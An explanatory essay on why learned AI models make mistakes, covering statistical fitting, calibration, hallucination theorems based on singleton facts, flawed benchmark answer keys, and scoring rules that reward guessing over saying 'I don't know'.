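# Why learned AI models make mistakes: statistical error, breadth against specialisation, and failure on unfamiliar problems

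## What does a learned model do when it answers, and what counts as a mistake?

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, weather forecasting systems, image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots are all examples. They make kinds of mistakes that ordinary software rarely makes. A chatbot may state a false date in a fluent sentence, give a different false date when asked again, or solve a hard problem and then fail an easier one.

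Many of these mistakes follow from the way developers train the models. Statistical fitting leaves some error even when it goes well. Breadth may reduce a model's accuracy on a single task, since it uses the same parameters for all its tasks. Models also often treat a new problem as though it were already in their data. Experiments are needed to determine how much each of these contributes, but they are hard to interpret without some background on what a model computes and who decides that an answer is wrong.

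### Rules and fitted models

A programmer who wants software to recognise leap years can write down the rule that a year must be divisible by 4 and, if it is a century year, also by 400. If the program gives a wrong answer, somebody can find the faulty line. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for deciding whether a driver in a photograph is holding a phone. Developers instead collect photographs labelled with the right answers and adjust a model's parameters until its outputs match those answers as closely as they can manage. No line in the result defines "phone". *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) recounts the case of a traffic camera system in eastern China that flagged a driver for using his phone when he was scratching his face. The two postures look alike in a still picture, and the model's learned boundary between them put this picture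 on the wrong side, so there was probably no faulty line to find.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Willison (2024), call perfect accuracy "intrinsically hard to achieve" for learned models. They observe that people tolerate imperfect accuracy in fraud detection and weather forecasting but expect a consumer product to behave like software.

A language model applies the same idea to text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) gives the example "Thanks for all the", where the model has to assign a probability to "fish" and to every alternative. Vassar College (2025) describes training as a loop. Developers have the model predict each next word in a large body of text from the words before it, compare the prediction with the actual word, and use gradient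 descent, a method that adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

The error that gradient descent shrinks is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ words $w_1,\dots,w_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

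The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that really came next, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, a word given 1% has a loss of 4.61, and a word given 100% has a loss of 0. Lowering the loss is the same as raising the probability the model gives to the observed text.

Suppose "fish" follows that opening in 30% of its occurrences in the data. The average loss is then lowest when the model gives "fish" a probability of exactly 30%. Training therefore pushes the model to match the frequency of each continuation, even those that usually don't come next. These frequencies are set by the training distribution, which is the range of cases in the training data and how often each kind occurs. The loss formula doesn't measure truth, so a falsehood that people often write can get a high probability,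 while a true statement that nobody wrote down gets one only if it can be inferred from patterns elsewhere in the data.

### From probabilities to an answer

A language model produces a list of probabilities for the next word, and a decoding method chooses one word from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Sampling draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each one to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. If three candidate words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature falls towards zero, the choice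 becomes greedy. Vassar College describes settings above 1 as flattening the probabilities towards pure randomness.

The model then adds the chosen token to the text and predicts the next one from the longer text (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*). An unlucky early choice therefore becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

Next-word training alone produces a base model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this training as density estimation, which means approximating the probability distribution that the training text came from. A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This can use examples of good answers, people's ratings of answers, or reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring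 outputs more likely. After post-training, the model's probabilities no longer simply track how often people write something. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It still produces one token at a time, but its final answer depends on a long stretch of its own text, in which it may make or correct calculation errors.

Kalai and colleagues trace a model's mistakes to the process of fitting it to data. They don't think word-by-word production is the cause, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

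### Priors and calibration

Whatever the training method, a model that has matched the frequencies in its data has in effect absorbed how common things are. Bayes' rule gives the exact way in which commonness and evidence ought to combine. Imagine a wood with two similar mushrooms, one making up 98% of the population and the other 2%. A ring on the stem occurs in 90% of the rare species and in 10% of the common one. Somebody picks a mushroom with a ring. The probability that it is the rare one is

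$$P(\text{rare}\mid\text{ring}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02 + 0.1\times 0.98} \approx 0.16.$$

A ring is nine times as likely on the rare species as on the common one, but "common" is still the better answer for a ringed mushroom because the common species had a much higher prior (the probability before anyone looks at the stem). That answer is wrong for about 16% of ringed mushrooms. No predictor can do better with only the ring to go on, so this is an irreducible error. A model doesn't have to carry out this calculation as a step. If it learns the right frequencies from mushrooms in this wood, its output will approximate the same number.

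In a second wood, where the two species are equally common, a mushroom with the same ring has a 90% probability of being the rare species. A model fitted in the first wood will still answer "common" and will be wrong about nine in ten ringed mushrooms.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration does not remove mistakes, but it makes them foreseeable, which would allow a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. However, a model can be calibrated while ignoring useful information. In the first wood, a model that reports a 16% chance of "rare" for ringed mushrooms is calibrated, and so is one that ignores the stem and reports 2% for every mushroom.

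Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about language. They take all the strings of text to which the model gives more than a threshold probability, and compare the total probability of those strings under the model with their total under the training distribution. They argue that the gap between the two totals is small after the first stage of training. But the gap is zero for a model that has learned nothing about the language and gives every string the same tiny probability, because no string clears the threshold and both totals are zero.

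### The same wrong answer, or a different one each time

The paper also reports two small trials with DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model considered state of the art in May 2025. Kalai and colleagues asked it to give the first author's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, and the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts.

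The birthday answers scatter, while the letter counts all miss on the same side. Statisticians call the scatter variance and the consistent miss bias, a word that here has nothing to do with prejudice. For numerical answers the two add up exactly:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

If the ten letter counts were five 2s and five 3s, their mean would be 2.5, which is 1.5 too high. The squared bias would be 2.25 and the variance 0.25, so nearly all of the average squared error of 2.5 would come from bias. (Textbooks usually define variance across models trained on different samples of data. Here it is the variance across repeated answers from one model.) Averaging many answers, or taking the most common one, reduces variance but does not correct bias. Greedy decoding also removes variance, but only by settling on one answer, which may be wrong.

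*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a larger measurement. FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark, a fixed set of several hundred original mathematics problems with known answers. It was funded by OpenAI, which develops GPT-5, the model tested. Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 of the problems. A single run solved 29% of them, but GPT-5 solved 46% at least once, so a good part of what any one run missed was due to random variation between runs. GPT-5 never solved the other 54%. Epoch then picked ten problems that no model had yet solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, and it solved none.

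That is strong evidence of persistent failure, but not quite of bias, because Epoch counted whether answers were right, not whether the wrong ones agreed. It also doesn't prove that the problems were beyond the model's ability. Epoch points out that a model with a 50% chance of getting each step right would need about 700 attempts at a ten-step problem to have a 50% chance of solving it at least once.

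### Error rates and the tests behind them

People speak of a model's error rate as though it were a property of the model, like its size. It belongs to a model and a set of cases together. Take a model that is right on 99% of common cases, which make up 95% of its use, and on 60% of rare ones, which make up the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.95\times 0.99 + 0.05\times 0.60 = 0.9705,$$

or 97.05%. The rare cases are a twentieth of the use and produce about two thirds of the errors. Somebody whose work is half rare cases would find the same model right 79.5% of the time, and neither figure is more correct than the other.

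In its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the benchmark's three easier tiers and 19% on the hardest. These scores don't measure only mathematical ability, because Epoch marked ten of the 290 easier problems and three of the 48 harder ones as wrong when the connection to the model kept failing. Wrong answers and missing answers also both score zero, so the scores don't distinguish mistakes from abstentions.

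To measure an error rate, someone must also decide which answers are errors. Chanda and Banerjee define an AI failure as a decision that goes against the objectives the system was designed for. By that definition, an assistant that repeats a popular myth has failed, but a base model that repeats it has not, because its objective was to predict text. In practice, a benchmark's answer key determines which answers count as errors, and answer keys have faults too.

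On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of part of its FrontierMath benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Expert mathematicians had reviewed the original problems, and Epoch AI had earlier reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. By October 2025 it estimated an error rate of 7% for the original release. In May 2026 it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board on the corrected set, and the ranking of models stayed similar.

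Some of the problems that GPT-5 failed 32 times out of 32 were therefore quite possibly faulty, though Epoch has not published how many. Other failures were real but no longer occur. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 87% on the corrected easier tiers in June 2026. Eight months earlier, Epoch had guessed that all the models then available would together score below 70% on the uncorrected versions, even at their best.

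The best-documented case in programming is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 materially flawed. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair fails if it uses a different name. In another, the description covers one fault, but the tests check repairs to three.

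The 59.4% applies to tasks that a model had already struggled with, so it is weak evidence about the typical task. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the rest. If no correct fix could pass those 82, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The leading models scored 80.9%.

Faulty tests can also inflate a model's score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention. The parameter apparently came from release notes in its training data. An audit of failures will also miss tests that accept incorrect repairs, because those repairs are counted as successes. OpenAI had recommended a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in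 coding evaluations*. It estimated there that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too, some because their tests accept incomplete repairs. Its human reviewers flagged that last fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and its automated review flagged it in 4.1%.

Faults of this kind account for a larger share of recorded errors as models improve. Suppose every correct answer is marked wrong on 5% of a test's items. These faulty items make up about a tenth of the recorded errors for a model that fails half of the sound items, and just over half for a model that fails one sound item in twenty.

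## Why can training not remove every error?

Suppose the same symptoms mean disease A in 70% of patients and disease B in the other 30%. A predictor that sees only the symptoms does best by always answering "A", which is wrong for 30% of patients. Training on more records would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 70% more precise. The error is irreducible when the symptoms are the only input, but adding a blood test that told the two diseases apart would remove it.

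A language model that samples its answers is wrong more than 30% of the time. Training pushes it to match the frequencies, so at a temperature of 1 it answers "A" for a random 70% of patients. It therefore answers "B" for 30% of the patients with A and "A" for 70% of the patients with B, which gives an error rate of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Greedy decoding would bring this back down to 30%. Even the ideal model has an average loss of 0.61 on this question, so a loss that has stopped falling doesn't by itself show whether the model has more to learn.

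A model that gives a false birthday lacks knowledge of the date. The error is not irreducible, because a person has only one date of birth, so a question that names the person has one right answer. Kalai and colleagues leave questions whose wording does not determine the answer out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the prompt or the response shows that the answer is wrong.

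A standard way to separate the sources of error is to compare a trained model with two ideals. Let $\text{err}^*$ be the error rate of the best possible predictor, and $\text{err}_{\mathcal G}$ the error rate of the best model in the family $\mathcal G$ that the developers are training. Then

$$\text{err} = \text{err}^* + (\text{err}_{\mathcal G}-\text{err}^*) + (\text{err}-\text{err}_{\mathcal G}).$$

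Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong 37% of the time, the best model of its type would be wrong 34% of the time, and the best possible model of any type would be wrong 30% of the time. Those 30 points are irreducible. Another 4 come from the type of model, and the last 3 come from too little data or from training that stopped short of the best parameters. Developers rarely know these numbers for a real system, but the three parts have different remedies, and more data can reduce only the last.

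### Answers that a model cannot express or compute

Trigram models, which dominated language modelling in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues use them to show that a model family can be too limited to avoid errors. In their example, a model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". A trigram model has only the words "out of" to go on in both cases, so it must give "her mind" the same probability, $q$, each time. It is then wrong with probability $1-q$ on the first opening and $q$ on the second, which averages to half the time whatever $q$ is and however much text the model is trained on.

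A longer window would fix this sentence, but the amount of data the model needs grows exponentially with the length of the window. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible two-word contexts and 125 trillion possible three-word contexts, and most of the three-word contexts will never occur in any training text. A richer family of models therefore tends to reduce the error that comes from overly simple models but increase the error that comes from limited data.

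Kalai and colleagues also attribute the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, writes the word out letter by letter and counts correctly, so a different way of training removed this consistent error. The two models probably had similar training data, which suggests that missing data did not cause V3's error.

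Other questions have an answer that the input fully determines but that no feasible computation can find. Decrypting a message is the usual example. If the cipher is secure, no program on a classical computer, including an AI system with superhuman abilities, can tell the right decryption from the wrong ones with a realistic amount of computing. Such a system can still avoid an error by declining to answer.

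### From recognising a false statement to producing one

Kalai and colleagues connect all of these sources of error to language models with a single theorem, based on the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that writes an answer has in effect chosen it over the alternatives, so if its training gives it no way to tell true answers from false ones, it will write false ones.

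They assume that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model because real text contains falsehoods that a base model may repeat. For a prompt $c$, let $V_c$ be the set of valid responses and $E_c$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. If the prompt asks for someone's birthday, $V_c$ contains the right date and "I don't know", and $E_c$ contains the 364 other dates.

They then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must label a response to a prompt as valid or as an error. Half of the test items are valid prompt-response pairs from the training distribution. The other half pair a prompt with a wrong response picked uniformly at random from $E_c$. Any language model can be used as a classifier by labelling a response valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/K$, where $K=\min_c|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong responses to any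 prompt. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364.

The theorem holds for any base model:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta.$$

On the left, $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model gives a wrong response when prompts occur with the same frequencies as in training. On the right, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model labels wrongly, which is 1/2 for random guessing. The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of wrong ones, so it is small when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. The last term, $\delta$, is the calibration gap described earlier, $|\hat p(A)-p(A)|$, where $A$ is the set of all prompt-response pairs above the threshold, $p(A)$ is its total probability in the training distribution and $\hat p(A)$ is its total probability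 under the model.

One of the two ways a model can fail the Is-It-Valid test is to give a wrong response a probability above $1/K$, so that the rule mislabels it as valid. Each wrong response makes up at most $1/(2K)$ of the test items for that prompt, but the model produces a mislabelled one with a probability above $1/K$. These responses therefore add at least twice as much to the model's own error rate as to its error rate on the test.

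The model may also give a valid response a probability of $1/K$ or less, so the rule rejects it. Let $P$ be the share of the training text that falls below this threshold. All of that text is valid, and valid items are half of the test, so it contributes $P/2$ to the test errors. Below-threshold responses are about as common in a calibrated model's output as in the training text, so they make up at least $P-\delta$ of the output. Few of them can be valid, because each prompt has at most $\max_c|V_c|$ valid responses, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/K$. The rest are errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

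The theorem's lower bound can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose a model must name a date for one unknown birthday, so that only the right date is a valid response, and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability is then just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. This mislabels half of the test items. Since $\delta$ is zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

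Suppose "I don't know" is also allowed, although the training text always gives a date. One model answers "3 July" to this question with complete confidence, and another always answers "I don't know". Both are poorly calibrated, with a large $\delta$ of about 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that either makes errors. The model that answers "I don't know" never does, but the one that answers "3 July" is still almost certainly wrong.

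### Why the calibration gap is small in a base model

The theorem would be of little interest if $\delta$ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason why ordinary training should keep it small. Imagine multiplying every above-threshold probability by a factor $s$ and rescaling the whole distribution so that it adds up to one again. As a function of $s$, the cross-entropy loss is

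$$L(s) = \text{constant} - p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(s\,\hat p(A) + 1-\hat p(A)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. The size of that slope is exactly $\delta$.

If a model gives above-threshold responses a total probability of 60% when they make up 50% of the text, the slope is 0.1, and a smaller $s$ will lower the loss. Setting $s$ to 2/3 brings the total down to 50%. A model with a sizeable gap could therefore reduce its loss with one crude adjustment, and gradient descent should find such an adjustment if the model is flexible enough to make it. This is an argument about where training should end up, not a measurement of any particular model.

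Kalai and colleagues cite measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4 as support. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already used the same plots in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, where they warned that calibration over four options differs from calibration over everything a model might write. Both differ from calibration over single tokens, which trigram models have automatically even though they mostly write gibberish.

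### Birthdays that appear only once

For some facts, one can estimate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ by counting. Kalai and Vempala first showed this for statements generated without a prompt, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to models that may answer "I don't know". Both papers deal with arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to anything else. In the later paper, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible ones and independently of all other questions, which is roughly true of birthdays.

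The key quantity is the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, the share of training statements that are the only mention of a fact. If a training set contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. If one statement is then removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the set does not include that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so there is also a roughly 20% chance that the training set lacks the birthday it gives. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

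The theorem guarantees errors on people whose birthday never appears in the training text. A model may memorise all 200,000 singletons, which only measure how often such people come up. When a birthday is missing from the training text, the date is independent of everything the model has seen, as if it had been drawn at random after training ended. On average, no classifier can then do better than chance at Is-It-Valid.

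For $N$ training examples, the resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

With a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the second term is 0.5 percentage points. The third term accounts for chance in the sample and is large unless $N$ is very large. Kalai and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the error rate of a calibrated model that memorises every date it has seen and guesses evenly about the rest. Again with 99% probability, that rate is at most $\text{sr}-\text{sr}/365+13/\sqrt N$. The table gives the floor and ceiling for a singleton rate of 20%, with the floor calculated before subtracting $\delta$.

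| Training examples | Floor for any model | Ceiling for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

Below about 330,000 training examples, the floor is negative and the bound is uninformative. At 100 million, the floor is close to the singleton rate, and the ceiling shows that it could not be raised by more than about two percentage points. The rule of thumb that a base model errs on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% are singletons therefore applies only when the training set is very large and the calibration gap $\delta$ is small. A gap of 8 percentage points would eliminate the floor at a million examples and lower it to 10% at 100 million.

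Collecting more text lowers the singleton rate if the same facts keep coming up, but Kalai and Vempala doubt that they always will. In many collections, including those that follow a power law, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. The web contains many meeting minutes and posts whose details nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which turns some repeated facts into singletons.

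The singleton theorem explains false birthdays much better than false citations. Chatbots became notorious for inventing titles of articles and books, but publications are rarely singletons, since authors, libraries and indexes all list them. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to get them wrong. They reach the same conclusion about facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. They suggest that limited capacity may cause the false references, because the same parameters have to store much else.

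### Testing the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in a setting where they could count every fact and every error. They took 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb, each a sequence of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied how often each fact was repeated, drew 5,000 training examples and trained a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. The model then generated 5,000 sequences, and they counted any sequence not among the 20,000 facts as a hallucination.

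When a few facts were repeated far more often than the rest, following a Pareto distribution, the singleton rate could be set anywhere between 0% and 80%. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with it, from about 0% to 45%. When the repetitions followed a bell curve instead, singleton rates stayed between about 70% and 90%, and their link with hallucination was much weaker.

At the top of the Pareto range, the error rate of 45% is 35 points below the singleton rate of 80%. Under the theorem, the other terms must make up this difference. With 5,000 examples, the allowance for chance is about 9 points at 99% confidence. If the bound applies to these data, the model's miscalibration must account for most of the remaining 26 points. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate.

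Miao and Kearns also deliberately increased the model's miscalibration by counting some training examples twice, which made it overconfident about them without changing which facts it had seen. Hallucinations fell by up to half, and fell most where singletons were common. Counting every example twice left the proportions unchanged, and the effect vanished, as expected. Miao and Kearns suggest that developers might put some duplicates back into their training data. However, the overconfident model probably avoids false statements largely by repeating what it has read, and the experiment did not test whether it answers questions any better.

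Like the trigram model in the earlier example, the bigram model uses too little context. It predicts a film's year from the genre alone, so it can combine facts that appear many times in its training data into a false sequence. Models with a longer window hallucinated less on the same data, so some of the 45% comes from the bigram model's short window rather than the rarity of the facts.

In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns tested Gemini, Google's language model. They invented a million statements about people debating a secret message found in an obscure cave, using random names and codes that no training text could contain. They put over a thousand of these statements at a time into the prompt. Across 100 rounds, Gemini made false statements more often as the singleton rate among the examples rose from 10% to 90%. When the repetition followed a bell curve, they found no relationship.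 This is evidence that the pattern extends to a large model, but Gemini was imitating examples in its prompt, not learning facts during training.

### Giving up calibration, and training perfectly

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid the errors that calibrated models must make. They work in Kalai and Vempala's original setting and look at a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model produces a statement that is not in its training data.

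In one direction the connection is immediate. If all the training text is true, every false statement must be new. In the other direction they need two assumptions, that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Let $K_F$ be the largest possible number of facts and $|U|$ the number of unseen statements. A new statement is then true with a probability of at most $K_F/|U|$, whichever one the model picks. It follows that, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$,

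$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate}\times\left(1-\frac{K_F}{\eta\,|U|}\right).$$

If at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true and $\eta$ is 1%, the term in brackets is 0.99. A model whose output is 30% new would then produce false statements at least 29.7% of the time. The formula doesn't include the size of the training set, so extra data helps only if it reduces the share of the model's output that is new.

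The result depends mainly on the second assumption, which rules out learning anything general from the data. A model that has learned arithmetic can write correct sums it has never seen, so its innovation rate would be high without any hallucination. In this setting, a statement also counts as false if it could never appear in the source, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain is a hallucination. The result is sound for arbitrary facts, where a new statement is a blind guess.

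Das and Srivastava tested n-gram models, which use a fixed window of preceding words, on 2,350 customer reviews. They labelled about 900 new outputs by hand and had four language models judge them too. The share of bad outputs closely followed the share of new ones. But the judges had to decide whether the text could be a review, so they were mostly separating sense from gibberish. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models, and that feedback on outputs might reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

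*Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a perfectly trained model with unlimited capacity can hallucinate. The estimate that minimises expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If the right answer is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the best estimate is 5, which is never right. The paper defines a hallucination as an output that is improbable under every hidden condition that might have produced the real outcome, and proves that for infinitely many distributions the loss-minimising estimate is a hallucination.

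This seems to contradict Kalai and colleagues, who point out that a model exactly matching an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but the two papers define an answer differently. Liu and colleagues extend their proof to cross-entropy, but there they treat the model's whole list of probabilities as its answer. If a question has two equally good answers, the ideal list gives each a probability of 50%. That list matches neither answer, so it counts as a hallucination. A language model, however, samples from the list instead of outputting it, so here it would give a good answer every time. The proof therefore applies to systems that output an average, such as a model predicting a single number, and we can conclude little from it about chatbots.

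Their experiment with language models doesn't change that. They fine-tuned two small Qwen models on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each, and measured how closely the models' answers resembled common wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. The larger model's score rose from 0.187 to between 0.210 and 0.217 after four rounds of training. The measure compares strings of characters, so a change in style could raise the score without affecting accuracy. They also describe their lower bound on the rate of hallucination as relatively loose.

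### What the impossibility results leave open

These results don't make hallucination inevitable for every system, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem that way. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else. A model that only recites passages from an error-free training set doesn't hallucinate either, but its innovation rate is zero. Both systems avoid hallucination by producing outputs that don't follow the distribution of the text, so they fail as models of language.

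Avoiding errors can make a system less useful. A database of stored answers can't help with a question nobody foresaw, and a model that only recites can't write a new letter. A developer can instead have a model abstain on arbitrary facts it has not learned while still writing freely about other things. This is consistent with the theorems, but they imply that next-word training alone won't produce it, because a base model outputs "I don't know" only about as often as its training text does. Whether post-training produces it depends partly on how much the scoring rules reward guessing.

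Kalai and Vempala also recommend looking facts up in a database when answering a question. Even a database built only from the training data could prevent false references, because that data contains the real titles, which the model may have failed to store. But it can't supply birthdays that the training text never gives, where the singleton bound guarantees errors, so developers would need other sources for those. A database also doesn't help with calculation errors such as the miscounted letters.

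Another reply is that some hallucination is inevitable but may be rare. Any model that gives every string some positive probability will eventually hallucinate, as Kalai and Vempala note, but the probability of hallucination may be tiny. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that any language model that runs within certain limits on computing time hallucinates on some tasks. A proof that errors exist does not establish a minimum error rate. Suppose a system is wrong only on its 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th answers, and so on for every square number. It never stops making errors, but it makes only 1,000 in its first million answers, or 0.1%, and the error rate keeps falling towards zero.

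*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies this difference in a formal game. An opponent picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must produce a string from the language that the opponent has not yet revealed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that for any countable collection, one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. Panigrahi and colleagues found an uncountable collection for which errors can never stop altogether, but their share of the output can fall toward zero.

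Their other results show that this can't be relied on. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower. For one collection, the opponent can keep any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. These collections are artificial. The 2024 result covers every collection of languages that computer programs can define, because all such collections are countable. However, it sets no limit on how long the errors may continue before they stop. A low error rate can also mislead, because an algorithm may keep repeating a few correct strings while most of its distinct strings are wrong.

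This is a good reply to proofs that show only that errors exist. It also weakens one of Das and Srivastava's results. When they restate their floor in terms of the facts missing from the training data, it shrinks by a factor of $K_F+1$. With a million possible facts and 20% of the probability on unseen ones, the floor is only 0.00002%, which is negligible.

The argument that errors can be made negligibly rare is much less effective against the singleton bound, because that bound limits the error rate itself. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a very large training set are singletons, meaning that they appear only once, a calibrated base model gets nearly a fifth of birthday questions wrong, which is not negligible. To lower the rate, the developers would have to find text that repeats the rare facts, or give up calibration by training the model to abstain. Even a negligible rate would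 hold only for questions that arrive in the same proportions as in the training text. Someone researching the family trees of obscure people asks almost entirely about dates that appear there once or not at all, and would get wrong answers more often.

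## How far can the error rate be lowered?

A model can abstain when asked for a birthday it has never read, instead of inventing one. But most tests of language models give developers a reason not to train it to abstain.

### When "I don't know" is the better answer

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

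$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above a confidence of $t$. Kalai and colleagues propose adding this rule to existing benchmarks. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 points and 90% gives 9. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

Most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Any guess with some chance of being right then scores better on average than "I don't know". If a model is asked for a birthday it has never seen, a random date earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I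 don't know" may still get a lower grade than a fair answer containing hallucinations. A developer who uses these scores to choose between two equally knowledgeable models will therefore pick the one that guesses.

Penalties for wrong answers change whether answering or abstaining scores better, but a model that abstains still gives up some correct answers. For example, a calibrated model might be 95% confident on 40 of 100 questions, 60% confident on 30 and 20% confident on the other 30. The table shows the average results if it answers every question, or only those where its confidence is above a threshold.

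| Answers if confidence is above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 | 24 | −52 |
| 50% | 56 | 14 | 30 | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| 75% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 75% removes 36 of the 38 errors, but also 24 of the 62 right answers. Losing those right answers to avoid the errors would be a bad trade in a pub quiz, but probably a good one when the questions are about drug doses.

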